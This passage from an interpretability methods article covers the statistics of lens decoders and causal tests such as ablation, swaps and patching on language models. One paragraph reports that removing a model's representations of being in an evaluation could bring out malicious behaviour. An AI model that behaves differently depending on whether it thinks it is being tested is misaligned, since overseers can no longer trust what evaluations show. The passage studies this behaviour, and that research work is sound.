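The difference is fairly precise, but the ratio could be half or twice the estimate. That uncertainty is too large to determine whether a hit at k = 100 is strong evidence, defined as a likelihood ratio above 10.

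Nearly all of this uncertainty comes from the term $1/FP$. Even with a million prompts that contain the target, the interval would only narrow to between 7.6 and 30. With 2,000 prompts without the target and 80 false hits, it would run from 12 to 19. Researchers who want a more precise likelihood ratio would therefore gain most from adding prompts without the target.

### How many negatives a strong claim needs

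Finding no false hits doesn't mean that the null rate is zero. According to the rule of three, which *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends for samples larger than 30, the upper 95% limit after no events in $n$ cases is about $3/n$. Zero false hits on 200 prompts therefore still allow a null rate of about 1.5%. (This is a one-sided limit; the two-sided exact interval reaches 1.8%.)

The cancer study *Normal-Tissue Absence, Rather Than Cross-Patient Prevalence, Limits a Fixed Splice-Junction Panel* looked for RNA sequences found in liver tumours but not in normal tissue. Requiring enough normal samples to support a claim of absence cut the candidates from 981 to 8. The others were so rare that they might well have been missing from the normal samples by chance. Similarly, if an auditor finds an alarming word in one model but in none of 20 control runs, the word might also be missing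 from the controls by chance.

If a study has no false hits and a hit rate of $h$, it needs about $3L/h$ negatives to show that the ratio is at least $L$. With one false hit, the 3 becomes about 4.7. The table assumes a hit rate of exactly 60%.

| Likelihood ratio of at least | Negatives needed with no false hits | With one false hit |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50 | 80 |
| 100 | 500 | 790 |
| 1,000 | 5,000 | 7,900 |

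Fifty negatives are enough for a strong claim only if the lens really has very few false hits. The constructed lens, with a true null rate of 4%, would need just over 600 negatives before the lower end of a typical interval passed 10. In a scan where 1 prompt in 1,000 contains the target, it takes several thousand negatives to show that a single hit is more likely right than wrong.

### Two decoders on the same prompts

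When researchers apply two lenses to the same prompts, they should compare the results prompt by prompt. Suppose the constructed lens finds 120 of the 200 targets at k = 100 and a rival lens finds 104. If the study had used separate prompts for each lens, the 8-percentage-point difference would have an interval from −2 to 18 points and a p-value of 0.11.

But the study can also count which targets each lens found.

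| | Rival hits | Rival misses |
|---|---|---|
| Constructed lens hits | 96 | 24 |
| Constructed lens misses | 8 | 72 |

McNemar's test uses only the 32 prompts on which the lenses disagree. If neither lens were better, each would win a disagreement half the time, like a fair coin. *MameLoshnLM* (2026), which compares two language models on Yiddish, calculates the p-value from exactly this binomial distribution. Here, a split at least as uneven as 24 to 8 has a probability of 0.007. *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026) uses an approximation,

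$$\chi^2=\frac{(|b-c|-1)^2}{b+c},$$

where $b$ and $c$ are the two kinds of disagreement. It gives 7.0, with a p-value of 0.008.

The p-value depends on how much the two lenses' successes overlap. If the totals were the same but one lens alone succeeded on 60 items and the other alone on 44, the p-value would be about 0.14. In the actual example, the paired interval runs from 3 to 13 points, much narrower than the unpaired one.

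Pairing also reduces the number of prompts a study needs. With the pattern of agreement in the table, about 190 prompts would give an 80% chance of detecting an 8-point difference, compared with about 600 per lens if each lens were tested on different prompts. *evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing evaluation results, can do these calculations in advance, including for items that are hard for both models.

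A McNemar test on the targets alone can still favour a lens that produces more hits overall. Researchers should subtract the hits on the matched control from the hit on the target for each prompt, then compare the differences between lenses. Ni and Zou compared the J-lens and the logit lens this way. These differences can take more than two values, so they need a paired interval rather than McNemar's test.

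### Prompts that share an entity or a template

Two hundred prompts rarely amount to 200 independent pieces of evidence. Ten questions about Spain may all succeed because "Spain" has a favourable vector, and twenty prompts from one template may all fail because of its last word. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, proposes clustered standard errors for related questions. For large samples, they come to

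$$SE_{\text{clustered}}=\frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_c D_c^2},$$

where $D_c$ is the number of hits in cluster $c$ minus the number expected from the overall hit rate. These differences grow when prompts in the same cluster tend to succeed or fail together. On DROP, a reading test with many questions per passage, clustering made Anthropic models' standard errors 3.05 times as large. Those questions were therefore worth about a ninth as many independent ones. The increase was 1.88-fold on a mathematics test with each question translated into several languages, but only 1.10-fold on another reading test.

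For clusters of equal size $m$, with a correlation $\rho$ between scores in the same cluster, the variance of the mean score grows by a factor of about $1+(m-1)\rho$. If 200 prompts come from 20 entities with ten prompts each, and $\rho$ is 0.3, the factor is 3.7 and the prompts give about as much information as 54 independent ones. Zero false hits would then be consistent with a null rate as high as roughly 5.5%, compared with 1.5% if all 200 prompts were independent.

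A bootstrap can account for this without a formula:

1. Draw entities at random with replacement until there are as many as in the study, keeping all of each entity's prompts and controls together.
2. Recalculate the effect size, including any choice of layer or k made on the same data.
3. Repeat a few thousand times and take the middle 95% of the results.

Ni and Zou's result for Qwen3.5-4B, a difference of 0.85, came from 54 cases with only 18 original entities. Resampling entities instead of cases lowered the bottom of the interval from 0.78 to 0.67, still above zero, and left the top at 0.92. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) similarly resamples whole questions rather than their paraphrases. It cites work by Messing that found standard errors in typical evaluations 40 to 60% too small.

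If templates matter as much as entities, the study should resample both. If the claim extends to new fits, it should also refit any fitted decoder on each resample. Lu resampled the training and test questions separately and refitted the directions each time. Lu averaged the results over a fixed range of layers, so the bootstrap didn't have to repeat a search for the best layer.

Bootstrapping fails when a study has no false hits, because every resample also has none and the interval for the null rate runs from zero to zero. The rule of three, applied to the number of independent clusters, is safer. Scoring 20 control words on each of 200 prompts produces fewer than 4,000 independent negatives, because controls on the same prompt share a readout and the same words often recur across prompts.

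### Many tasks and repeated looks

A study that tests many combinations of task, model and lens will find some significant differences by chance. *Cross-Lingual Steering for Figurative Language Generation* (2026) made 408 comparisons in its main analysis. If there were no real effects, we would expect about 20 of them to be significant at the 5% level.

Two corrections for multiple comparisons are common. Holm's method limits the chance of any false finding. It compares the smallest of $m$ p-values with $0.05/m$, the next with $0.05/(m-1)$ and so on, and stops at the first p-value above its threshold. The Benjamini–Hochberg method limits the expected share of false findings among those reported. It finds the largest $i$ for which the $i$-th smallest p-value is at most $0.05\,i/m$, and accepts the results with the $i$ smallest p-values.

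Suppose six tasks have p-values of 0.001, 0.009, 0.012, 0.030, 0.045 and 0.60. At the 0.05 level, five pass without correction, four pass under Benjamini–Hochberg and three pass under Holm. Holm is the better choice if each task supports a separate headline claim, and Benjamini–Hochberg is better if the results are leads for further study. Cross-Lingual Steering used Benjamini–Hochberg. Ni and Zou applied Holm's method to 15 registered tests with clustered intervals, and 14 remained significant.

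The correction must cover every comparison the researchers made, including any they didn't report. It must also account for repeated looks at the data. Someone who tests after each of five equal batches of prompts, and stops as soon as p falls below 0.05, has about a 14% chance of a false positive. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) provides confidence intervals that remain valid when researchers monitor an interpretability experiment as it runs.

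Confidence intervals do not account for a badly chosen null baseline or a wrong reference standard. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* distinguishes estimation error, which standard statistics can address, from a mismatch between what a study measures and what it claims. Testing more prompts reduces estimation error but does not correct such a mismatch.

### A model results table

*How large an effect would we have seen?* (2026), a study of decoding speech from EEG, reports the number of trials, the chance level, a significance threshold and a bootstrap interval for every result. The table below adapts that practice to the constructed lens and its rival at k = 100, using additional invented data for the rival. The simple intervals apply because each target is present in only one prompt and the prompts come from unrelated templates.

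| Measure (95% interval) | Constructed lens | Rival lens | Paired difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hits, target present | 120/200, 60% (53–67%) | 104/200, 52% (45–59%) | 8 points (3 to 13) |
| Hits, target absent | 8/200, 4% (2.0–7.7%) | 6/200, 3% (1.4–6.4%) | 1 point (−2 to 4) |
| Hit rate minus null rate | 0.56 (0.48–0.63) | 0.49 (0.41–0.56) | 0.07 (0.01 to 0.13) |
| Likelihood ratio of a hit | 15 (7.5–30) | 17 (7.8–39) | Too imprecise to compare |
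| Probability of a better rank when the target is present | 0.84 (0.80–0.88) | 0.86 (0.82–0.90) | −0.02 (−0.05 to 0.01) |

The constructed lens finds more targets in the top 100, even after subtracting false hits. But the table gives no reason to trust this lens's individual hits more than the rival's, and the rival may be slightly better over the full ranking. A paper that reported only "60% against 52%, p = 0.007" would leave out the false hits and the full-ranking results.

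A few sentences can report the main result in full: "We applied the lens at the last prompt token and at one layer chosen on separate prompts. It ranked the exact target token in the top 100 of 128,256 tokens on 120 of 200 prompts whose answer depends on that token (60%), and on 8 of 200 matched prompts whose answer depends on another word of the same kind (4%). The difference is 56 percentage points (95% interval 48 to 63), and the likelihood ratio is 15 (95% interval 7.5 to 30)."

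## Whether the model uses what was decoded

The sample report at the end of the last section would convince most readers that the word can be read from the hidden state. To find out whether the model needs "Spain" to answer "Madrid", researchers have to change the hidden state and see what happens to the output.

### Removing, swapping and patching

Ablation removes a direction. If $v$ is a lens's vector for "Spain", researchers subtract the part of the hidden state that lies along it,

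$$h' = h-\frac{v\cdot h}{v\cdot v}\,v,$$

and let the remaining layers run. If the model needs the concept, it should get worse at naming the capital.

A swap exchanges one concept for another. To turn a spider into an ant, Gurnee and colleagues calculate the amounts of the two lens vectors, $c_s$ and $c_a$, that together best reproduce the hidden state. They then exchange the amounts:

$$h' = h+(c_a-c_s)\,v_s+(c_s-c_a)\,v_a.$$

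A state with 6 units of "spider" and 1 of "ant" ends up with 1 unit of "spider" and 6 of "ant". The part of the state at right angles to both vectors stays the same.

Patching copies a hidden state from a run on another prompt, such as one about the Eiffel Tower. It needs no lens vector, but it also copies everything else in that state.

All three can change the output for the wrong reason, so each needs its own control.

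| Intervention | Result that suggests use | Another explanation | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ablation | The model gets worse at questions that need the concept | Any disturbance of that size would do the same | Remove another concept that is equally strong in the same state, and test unrelated questions too |
| Swap | The answer changes to the one that fits the new concept | The new vector contains some of the answer | Swap the answers directly and compare the layers where each swap works |
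| Patching | The answer changes to the one that fits the other prompt | Something else in the other prompt causes the change | Patch from prompts that share the concept and differ in other ways |

Random directions are a weak control for ablation. If a hidden state has 4,096 numbers, a random direction typically accounts for about 1/4,096 of its squared length, so removing that direction changes almost nothing. The control direction should account for about as much of the squared length as the target's direction does.

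*Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) describes an experiment that made corresponding changes in two language models and measured how well the effects on their outputs agreed. The first patch changed too much, because it overwrote the hidden state at every position with one averaged vector. This pushed both models toward the same frequent words, and a control made from random tokens scored 0.70, against 0.39 for the genuine pair. When the researchers instead patched in only a difference at one position, the controls scored at most 0.23 and the genuine pairs at least 0.67.

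### Features that pass the nulls and fail the ablation

The same paper measures how often a descriptive test and an ablation agree. The researchers trained sparse autoencoders on two layers each of Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M, then labelled each feature with the token it best predicts. A feature's enrichment is how many times more often that token comes next when the feature is active than in general. Features with an enrichment above 4 pass the descriptive test.

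To check this test, the researchers ran four nulls in each of the four configurations: a random direction, a real feature with its coordinates scrambled, a real feature with noise added, and a feature that is almost never active. All 16 nulls failed the test. They were easy to reject, since none scored above 1.2, while the real features used to make the noisy versions scored 137 to 187 without the noise. Even if the 16 were independent, zero passes would be compatible with a false-positive rate of up to 17%.

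The researchers then took the 150 most enriched features from each configuration and subtracted each feature's contribution from the hidden state, on text they had not used for labelling. Removing a feature supported its label if it hurt prediction of the labelled token significantly more than it hurt other predictions. Each feature had three matched controls from the same layer, which were active about as often and as strongly but had other labels. Of the 600 features, 405 had a control and enough occurrences of their token.

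As a positive control, the researchers also removed the direction that most raises the model's score for the labelled token, which should make the model worse at predicting that token.

| Model and layer | Enriched features supported | Matched controls supported | Positive controls detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M, layer 4 | 24% | 0% | 79% |
| Pythia-160M, layer 8 | 54% | 0% | 100% |
| Pythia-410M, layer 8 | 42% | 2% | 7% |
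| Pythia-410M, layer 16 | 58% | 0% | 55% |
| All | 45% | 0.5% | |

The difference between 45% and 0.5% has an interval from 29 to 58 points, so enrichment is clearly informative about what a feature does. But the ablation gave no support for more than half of the features that passed the enrichment test.

The exact figures depend on choices the researchers made late. Their first run followed a plan fixed in advance and gave 46% for features against 7% for controls. They then changed several parts of the procedure, including the definition of a feature's label. Counting features with too few occurrences as unsupported would lower the 45% to 31%. The large gap between features and controls appeared in both runs.

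### Acceptance rates as diagnostic measures

*Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* proposes three rates for judging such tests, and each has a close relative among the diagnostic measures.

| Rate | Definition | Diagnostic counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Null acceptance rate | Share of known nulls that pass | False-positive rate |
| Positive acceptance rate | Share of known genuine cases that pass | Sensitivity |
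| Consequence agreement rate | Share of passing candidates that a second, independent test supports | Positive predictive value |

The first two hold only for the nulls and genuine cases that the researchers chose. The third, like any predictive value, depends on which candidates are tested. The agreement rate was 55% for the 10 most enriched features in each configuration and 45% for the top 150. Between 605 and 1,453 features per configuration passed the threshold, and nobody has tested the rest of them.

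The agreement rate also treats the ablation as a reference standard, although the ablation makes errors of its own. Let $p$ be the share of passing features that really have the supposed effect, $s$ the sensitivity of the ablation test and $f$ its false-positive rate. The agreement rate $C$ is then

$$C=p\,s+(1-p)\,f,\qquad\text{so}\qquad p=\frac{C-f}{s-f}.$$

In the two Pythia-160M configurations combined, the ablation supported 40% of the features and none of the matched controls, and it detected 90% of the positive controls. If it detects real features at the same rate, the true share is 44%. However, the positive controls were chosen for their strong effect on the token, and real features may have weaker effects that are easier to miss. If the ablation detected only 60% of real features, the true share would be 67%.

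The formula gives an impossible 800% for layer 8 of Pythia-410M. Removing the positive-control direction at that layer usually hurt other predictions more than the intended one, so the control failed and can't be used to measure the ablation's sensitivity. The researchers rightly left both Pythia-410M configurations out of their sensitivity estimate.

A different intervention, switching features on where they are normally inactive, helped predict the labelled token for 65% of the 405 features. Including ablation, 70% of the features passed at least one of the two tests. The switching-on test had no matched controls, so some of its successes may come from disturbing the model in general. Still, a feature that fails one test may pass another, so it is safer to describe a feature that fails ablation as "unsupported by ablation" than as "unused".

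### Swapping the hidden step

The swaps of hidden intermediates in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* are stronger evidence of use than its readouts or its ablations. A swap is expected to produce a particular new answer, which a general disturbance is unlikely to do, while an ablation is expected only to make performance worse.

The systematic test used 50 two-hop prompts and swapped each intermediate for another chosen at random from the same category. A swap counted as a success only if the answer that fits the new intermediate became the model's top prediction. This happened in 54% of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

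The lens vector for "spider" might contain a little of "8", in which case the swap would change the answer without a second reasoning step. Gurnee and colleagues therefore also swapped the answers directly and varied the layers where they intervened. Swapping the intermediate concept, such as "spider", took effect earlier than swapping the answer, by a median of about 17% of the network's depth. This gap also counts against a direct route from a general "Frenchness" to "Paris", because if the model used that route, swapping "France" and swapping "Paris" should work at about the same depth.

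In a rhyming couplet, the swap changed the word before the swapped one. Claude had planned to end a line with "the coming fight". After the researchers replaced "fight" with "light", it wrote "morning light" instead. Pushing the model to say "light" alone would not explain why "coming" became "morning".

All these swaps use vectors from the lens, so they can't show how the model's own representation of a concept is built. To estimate that representation separately, the researchers averaged hidden states over prompts that imply the same intermediate through different clues, then subtracted the average over all intermediates. They split the resulting vector into a part made of 25 J-lens vectors, which held about 10 to 15% of its variance, and a remainder. Over 90 prompts, swapping the first part produced the predicted answer 61% of the time, about as often as swapping the plain lens vectors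 (60%). Swapping the remainder, which held most of the variance, produced it 28% of the time.

Even that 28% depended mostly on the J-lens directions. When the researchers held those directions at their original values in all later layers, the success rate fell to 6%. Later layers had evidently been using the remainder to rebuild the concept along them. Without this control, the remainder would have looked like a second, independent representation.

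Gurnee and colleagues also used interventions to compare the lenses. On multihop prompts, removing the J-lens vector for the intermediate changed the model's output probabilities about twice as much as removing the logit lens or tuned lens vector did. Swaps along J-lens vectors also produced the predicted answer substantially more often, at all three model sizes. The J-lens was also better at reading intermediates, and together these results suggest that its vectors lie closer to the directions the model computes with.

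The ablation result is less informative than the swap comparison, because J-lens vectors are by construction directions that tend to change what the model says, and the ablation measure counts any change in the output, whether or not it concerns the intermediate. The swap comparison counts only the predicted answer. A logit lens hit may still be correct despite both results, since a lens can name the right word and still supply a poor vector for changing it. Among versions of the J-lens, for example, the default was slightly better at reading intermediates, but a version that ignores changes in attention could have larger effects when ablated.

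Interventions are harder to interpret when the model writes a long response. Gurnee and colleagues found that removing representations of being in an evaluation, such as "fake" and "fictional", could bring out malicious behaviour. The removal may have changed the model's assessment of its situation. It may also have made the model less likely to write such words, which would have influenced the rest of its response. This second explanation is less likely when the prompt calls for a one-word answer.

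### Readable but unused

In another experiment, Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude short passages in a language the text never names, along with one of four kinds of task. With a Spanish passage, "Spanish" appeared in the J-lens readouts about equally often across all four tasks. The researchers then swapped "Spanish" for "French" at the tokens of the question.

| Task | Effect of the swap |
|---|---|
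| Name the language | "Spanish" became "French" |
| Answer a question that depends on the language, such as a famous author who wrote in it | García Márquez became Victor Hugo |
| Continue the passage | Still fluent Spanish |
| Say whether the passage changes language partway through | Still the correct answer |

Across eight passages, answers to the first two kinds of task followed the swap on almost every trial, while answers to the other two hardly changed. A poor vector can't explain the failures, because the same swap worked on the same passages in the first two kinds of task. But the swap didn't change the passage itself, so the model could still get the language from there. The result shows that continuing in Spanish doesn't depend on the representation at the question tokens, but the model may still use a representation of Spanish elsewhere.

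Latent reasoning models allow a larger test, because their intermediate steps are vectors that researchers can replace or leave out. Dilgren and Wiegreffe decoded complete solutions from such models, but they call their evidence correlational. They also summarise a December 2025 patching experiment on a version of CODI built on Llama 3.2 1B, which directly tested whether the model uses what was decoded.

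One problem describes a team of 3 that recruits 5 members, after which everyone recruits 2 more. The model has to compute 3 + 5 = 8, then 8 × 2 = 16, then 8 + 16 = 24. The logit lens decoded 8 at the third latent vector and 16 at the fifth, but most of the other tokens were hard to interpret. It also gave intermediate values high probability on problems the model got wrong, so the readout alone couldn't show what those values contributed to the answer.

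The researchers then replaced one latent vector at a time with an average taken from other problems. Accuracy stayed the same when those problems had the same intermediate value as the original. It fell notably when they had a different value, but only for the third and fifth vectors. With a different value in the fifth vector, the model gave the answer that fits that value much more often than it did with a random vector, although it still often gave another answer. The average over problems with the same value is a good control because it keeps that value and averages out the other details of the original problem.

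A further test removed the specific numbers from the model's representation of the prompt, which left the model almost unable to answer. Restoring the two original latent vectors brought accuracy back to about 20%, compared with 55% on intact prompts. Averaged vectors for the same intermediate values worked equally well, while averaged vectors for different values did not help. For these problems, the two vectors evidently store the intermediate values, and the model uses them.

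The results are very different on logic puzzles, which ask whether something belongs to a category given rules such as "every wumpus is a zhorpus". Dilgren and Wiegreffe ended the latent reasoning early and recorded how many of the six steps each model needed before its answer stopped changing. Separately, they replaced every latent vector with the average for its position.

| Model | Steps needed, arithmetic | Steps needed, two logic datasets | Accuracy change with averages, arithmetic | Accuracy change with averages, logic |
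|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coconut, GPT-2 Small | 69% | 0–0.1% | −26.0 points | 0 |
| CODI, GPT-2 Small | 54% | 0.5–4.0% | −31.5 points | +0.2 points |
| Coconut, Llama 3.2 1B | 23% | 0% | −5.8 points | 0 |
| CODI, Llama 3.2 1B | 38% | 0.7% | −25.0 points | −0.1 to 0 points |

On logic tasks, the models almost always gave the same answer with no latent steps. Earlier researchers had decoded candidate categories from Coconut's latent vectors on one of these datasets and taken them as signs that the model was searching through several paths. Dilgren and Wiegreffe found that the leading candidate was the model's final answer. The vectors did contain that answer, but the model didn't need them to produce it. The model might still perform some kind of search while processing the prompt, or when it has all six latent steps.

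The arithmetic columns show that those models need information in their latent vectors, but showing that each number in a decoded solution matters would require patching one value at a time, as in the CODI experiment.

### When an intervention fails

An intervention can fail because the model doesn't use the concept. It can also fail because the researchers chose a poor vector, or applied it in the wrong place or at the wrong strength, or because the model can reach the answer another way.

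Ni and Zou faced this problem with agents that had switched to the majority's wrong answer while the premise of their original answer remained readable. In an exploratory experiment, they added the J-lens direction for that premise, such as "Spain", at the last token of the prompt and checked whether the original answer, such as "Madrid", became the most likely one. For comparison, they added random directions and directions for an unrelated entity of the same kind. They also added the direction for the original answer itself as a positive control.

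| Direction added | Qwen3.5-4B | Qwen3.6-27B |
|---|---|---|
| Original premise | 41% (29–54%) | 19% (14–25%) |
| Unrelated entity | 8% (4–19%) | 9% (5–14%) |
| Random | 6% | 5% |

Ni and Zou picked the strength used for these figures after seeing which one worked best. At higher strengths, the effect of the premise disappeared, while random directions restored the answer more often. The evidence is good for the smaller Qwen model but weaker for the larger one, where the intervals for the premise and the unrelated entity meet.

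In Gemma, adding the premise restored the answer in at most 4% of cases, no better than adding the unrelated entity, although the premise was about as readable there as in Qwen3.6-27B. In Llama, it restored the answer in 0% of cases. The positive control restored the original answer in 66 to 98% of cases in all four models, so the injection method worked, and the failure in Gemma comes from the premise or its vector. Gemma may have stopped using the premise, or it may use it at another position or along a direction that the lens vector barely matches. Ni and Zou therefore don't conclude that the premise plays no role.

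Llama's failure is even weaker evidence. The premise was hardly readable in the setting where the injection was tried, and the test was not repeated with the agent's earlier answer hidden, where the premise was much clearer.

These agents had given the majority's answer while their premise could be decoded from their activations, so the amount already present was not enough to determine what they said. Injecting more of it can restore the original answer in the Qwen models, but even these successes show only that the models can still get from the premise to the answer.

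Poor vectors probably explain some failures in other experiments. Gurnee and colleagues swapped words such as "France" and "China" across 16 kinds of question, including ones about capitals, languages and continents. The swap produced the predicted answer in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when they doubled its strength. It failed most often when the original word was weak in the hidden state. Swaps worked best for countries and poorly for number words. The model may handle small numbers outside the space that the J-lens reads, or it may represent them inside that space along directions that differ from the vectors for number tokens. Building a vector for each number from averaged hidden states, as in the test with 90 prompts, would help distinguish these explanations.

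A redundant pathway can hide a concept's role even when the vector captures the concept perfectly. If a model stores "Spain" at both "Familia" and the last token, and either copy is enough to produce "Madrid", removing one copy won't change the answer. Testing each position separately would therefore suggest that neither matters. Researchers can check for this by removing both copies at once and comparing the result with a control that removes a different, equally strong concept from the same two positions.
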